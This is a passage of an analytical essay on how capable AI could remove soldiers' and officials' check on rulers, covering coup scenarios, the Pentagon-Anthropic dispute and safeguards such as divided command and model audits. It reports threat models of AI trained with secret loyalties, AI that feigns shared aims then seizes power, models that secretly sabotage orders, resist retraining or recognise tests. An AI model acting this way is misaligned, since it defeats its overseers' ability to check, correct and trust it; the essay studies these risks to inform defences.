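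Davidson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a sudden seizure of power. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks, a level far beyond the models of 2025. In one of their scenarios, a government under pressure from a foreign rival rushes robot soldiers into service. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders that could help him stage a coup. He would not need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Afterward he could replace even the human supporters who helped him.

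The chief executive of an AI company could be a danger as well as the head of state. According to Davidson and colleagues, he could have the company's models train their successors to be secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until the military bought a system loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A government that seized a company's AI to secure its own supremacy might likewise acquire a force loyal to the executive.

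A shortage of staff restrains governments even when nobody refuses orders, because they often lack the people to use their legal powers fully. Amodei gives an example in his statement on the Department of War. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of each person's life for the whole population at once, while human analysts could hardly do this for more than a few suspects.

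### An order to fire on a crowd

If a ruler with an army of 100,000 conscripts orders 1,000 of them to fire on a peaceful crowd in the capital and 5% refuse, the other 950 can still carry out the order. To save the crowd, refusal has to spread, as it did in Petrograd, and that depends on whether each soldier thinks his comrades will join him. The ruler can make obedience more likely by bringing in troops from a distant province. But many people have to learn of the order, any of them may warn the crowd, and the conscripts eventually go home to live among people who know what they did.

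Now suppose he has a fleet of armed drones and 50 operators. He can choose each operator for loyalty and pay them all extravagantly. A $500 million bonus fund would give each operator $10 million, compared with only $5,000 each for 100,000 conscripts.

How much the operators' refusal can achieve depends on the design of the controls. Let each operator have a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If each commands a fixed share of the drones and the attack needs at least 40 of the 50 operators, it goes ahead only about 8% of the time. If any operator can take over the whole fleet, it goes ahead unless all 50 refuse, which practically never happens. Even if each operator had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them did would be

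0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

The operators also have power over the ruler, because together they could depose him, as the palace guard deposed several Roman emperors. He depends on each operator far more than on any one conscript. But the crowd gains little from this, since the operators can use their position to demand money or a share of power for themselves.

Finally, suppose that one person holds the cryptographic keys needed to command the drones. He could then order them to shoot the crowd, and no one else would be able to refuse. He would still need people to repair the drones, run the power stations and make the chips, unless robots did that work too. But the attack would be over in an hour, and a strike by chip workers might take months to weaken the fleet.

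As a ruler comes to need fewer people, he faces less risk of mutiny and becomes more dangerous to the population. Elias expected revolts and rulers' need for subordinates to break up a monopoly or bring it under wider control. A ruler with sole control of a sufficiently capable and self-sustaining AI would have much less to fear from revolt and little need to share power.

### The supplier as vassal

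No ruler can yet govern without soldiers and officials, and governments that want the best AI still need the companies that build it. The dispute between the US military and Anthropic tested how much influence this gives a company.

Anthropic signed its contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a blog post written at the height of the dispute, the contract originally bound the military to the company's ordinary usage policy. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

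Amodei's case against autonomous weapons bears on premise 6. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops exercise every day. He accepted that autonomous weapons might eventually prove vital, and offered to help make them more reliable. But "more reliable" could mean that a weapon never mistakes a civilian for a soldier or, to a ruler, that it never questions an order.

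The Pentagon denied wanting either of the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. He objected to giving a supplier a veto over operational decisions, writing in a post quoted by Common Dreams, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms."

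Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events and quotes the later court opinion at length. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company. Three days later, his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

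In Weber's terms, the military was fighting with equipment it did not own, like an overlord whose vassal brought his own weapons to war, and it wanted to end the owner's say over its use. Explaining the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

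Courts have so far ruled both ways. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's designation under a broader law. The majority assumed that Anthropic meant well, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026),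 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon could replace Anthropic. In Astral Codex Ten's view, the main difficulty would be the nuisance of connecting another company's model to classified networks. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, even as nearly 1,000 of their employees urged them to resist the Pentagon's pressure. A company's refusal, like a regiment's, stops the government only if the others refuse too.

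It is also debatable whether companies should have this power. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, argued that elected leaders should regulate the military, and that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as one. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) replied that a democracy lets people decline work they oppose. He also cited a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favor letting AI companies restrict military use as to favor letting the military use the tools however it wants. Luckey's objection works well against a company that tries to supervise a war through its terms of service, but is much weaker against one that says in advance what it will not supply. Still, a company's decisions reflect the judgment of a few unelected executives, rather than that of people from all over the country, as in a conscript army.

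### Whether employees can take the soldiers' place

The employees of AI companies are a larger group, and many of them want somebody to be able to slow the technology down. In an open letter published on July 28, 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research on new AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

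The letter's signatories asked for government action rather than refusing to work. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. A chief executive was among them, so the letter is also weak evidence of whether staff can restrain their employers.

Better evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. The employees had great power, but they used it to restore a chief executive whom the board was supposed to oversee.

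That power may not last. A walkout would hurt a laboratory less if its AI agents could keep working during it, and the signatories of the July letter work on the technology that would make this possible. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, its own programming agent. Engineers still decide what to build and judge whether it works, so this does not mean the company could run without four fifths of them.

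### When the AI is the staff

Once AI does the work of soldiers and officials, the ruler has to worry about whether the AI will obey. According to Astral Codex Ten, Claude resists retraining for evil uses, though Anthropic could probably overcome this with a lot of work. Davidson and colleagues consider a worse case, in which someone stages a coup using AI that only pretends to share his aims. The coup might succeed, but the AI might then seize power for itself.

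A model that secretly resists bad orders is a poor substitute for an official who openly refuses them. Nixon's Attorney General resigned in public, so other people could judhis reasons. Nobody can judge the reasons for a refusal they don't know about, and the model might just as easily sabotage a lawful order. Secret resistance may also be getting harder to detect. Developers look for it partly in the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors did.

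Copies of a model are also likely to all obey or all refuse. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 50% chance of refusing, about 500 of them will refuse. If 1,000 drones run the same model and all make the same decision, there is a 50% chance that they all fire. The ruler can test the order on the model thousands of times in simulation and retrain it until it obeys, or he can lie to it. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI will usually know less than a person about its circumstances, so it may be easier to persuade that the crowd is an invading force.

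The ruler could not fully trust simulations to show whether a model would obey an order to fire. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra can tell when people are testing it, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its own tests much less useful. A model that fired in every simulation might still refuse to fire in the street. This uncertainty might make a ruler more cautious, but it should not reassure his subjects, because a model that ignores its owner may be pursuing a goal that nobody chose.

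### Substitutes for human refusal

If neither companies nor machines can be trusted to refuse when they should, governments would have to build other restraints. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing command, so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and buying that AI from several independent developers. In the example of the 50 operators, dividing command would mean building the drones so that nobody could take over another operator's share.

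Armed forces already divide control of nuclear missiles, which two officers must act together to launch. This rule protects the president from rogue officers, but not the public from the president, who can order a launch alone. To replace soldiers' ability to refuse orders, divided control would have to include somebody the ruler cannot dismiss, such as a court or a committee of the legislature. It would also have to withstand hacking. If several suppliers used the same leading model to write their software, a single flaw might give an attacker control of all their weapons. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but the Pentagon dispute showed that it also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses.

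Developers could also train the AI to put the law above any person's orders and to reject requests to bypass security or plant secret loyalties. This should work best when the violation is flagrant. But in a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may disagree about what is lawful, and the AI would have to choose among them. An AI that obeys the law would also allow whatever the law fails to forbid, such as buying people's location records. Outsiders may never learn of a violation, and Astral Codex Ten doubts that Anthropic could have challenged one in court if everything about it was classified. Hegseth's worry also applies here, because an AI that can refuse an unlawful order may wrongly refuse a lawful one during a battle.

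Rules are little use if the AI has a secret loyalty, so Davidson and colleagues also want audits of the models, their training data and the code that trains them. The auditors would have to check that the model in the drones is the one they examined, and repeat the audit after every update. There would be many updates, because the military cannot rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber", according to the appeals court quoted in Bot Mutiny. A monopoly makes auditing harder, because auditors need AI good enough to find what a leading laboratory might have hidden. If there is only one such laboratory, they may have to borrow that AI from the people they are investigating. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, which is nearly the opposite of what the disarmament model recommends.

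Kings needed soldiers, who had consciences whether or not kings wanted them to. Divided keys, legal limits and audits exist only if a government installs them, and a later government can remove them. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader might remove many of them, but argue that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone and that other powerful people would resist. They also think leaders have good reason to agree to such limits now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power.

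A government could also keep humans in some posts. A law could require human police and soldiers, without AI weapons, for any use of force at home. This would put the country at little disadvantage against foreign rivals, because controlling protesters doesn't require the reaction speed that stopping a missile does. Armies that fight abroad are under much more pressure to automate. A ruler could also use those armies' drones at home, so the law would protect protesters only if someone else could prevent that.
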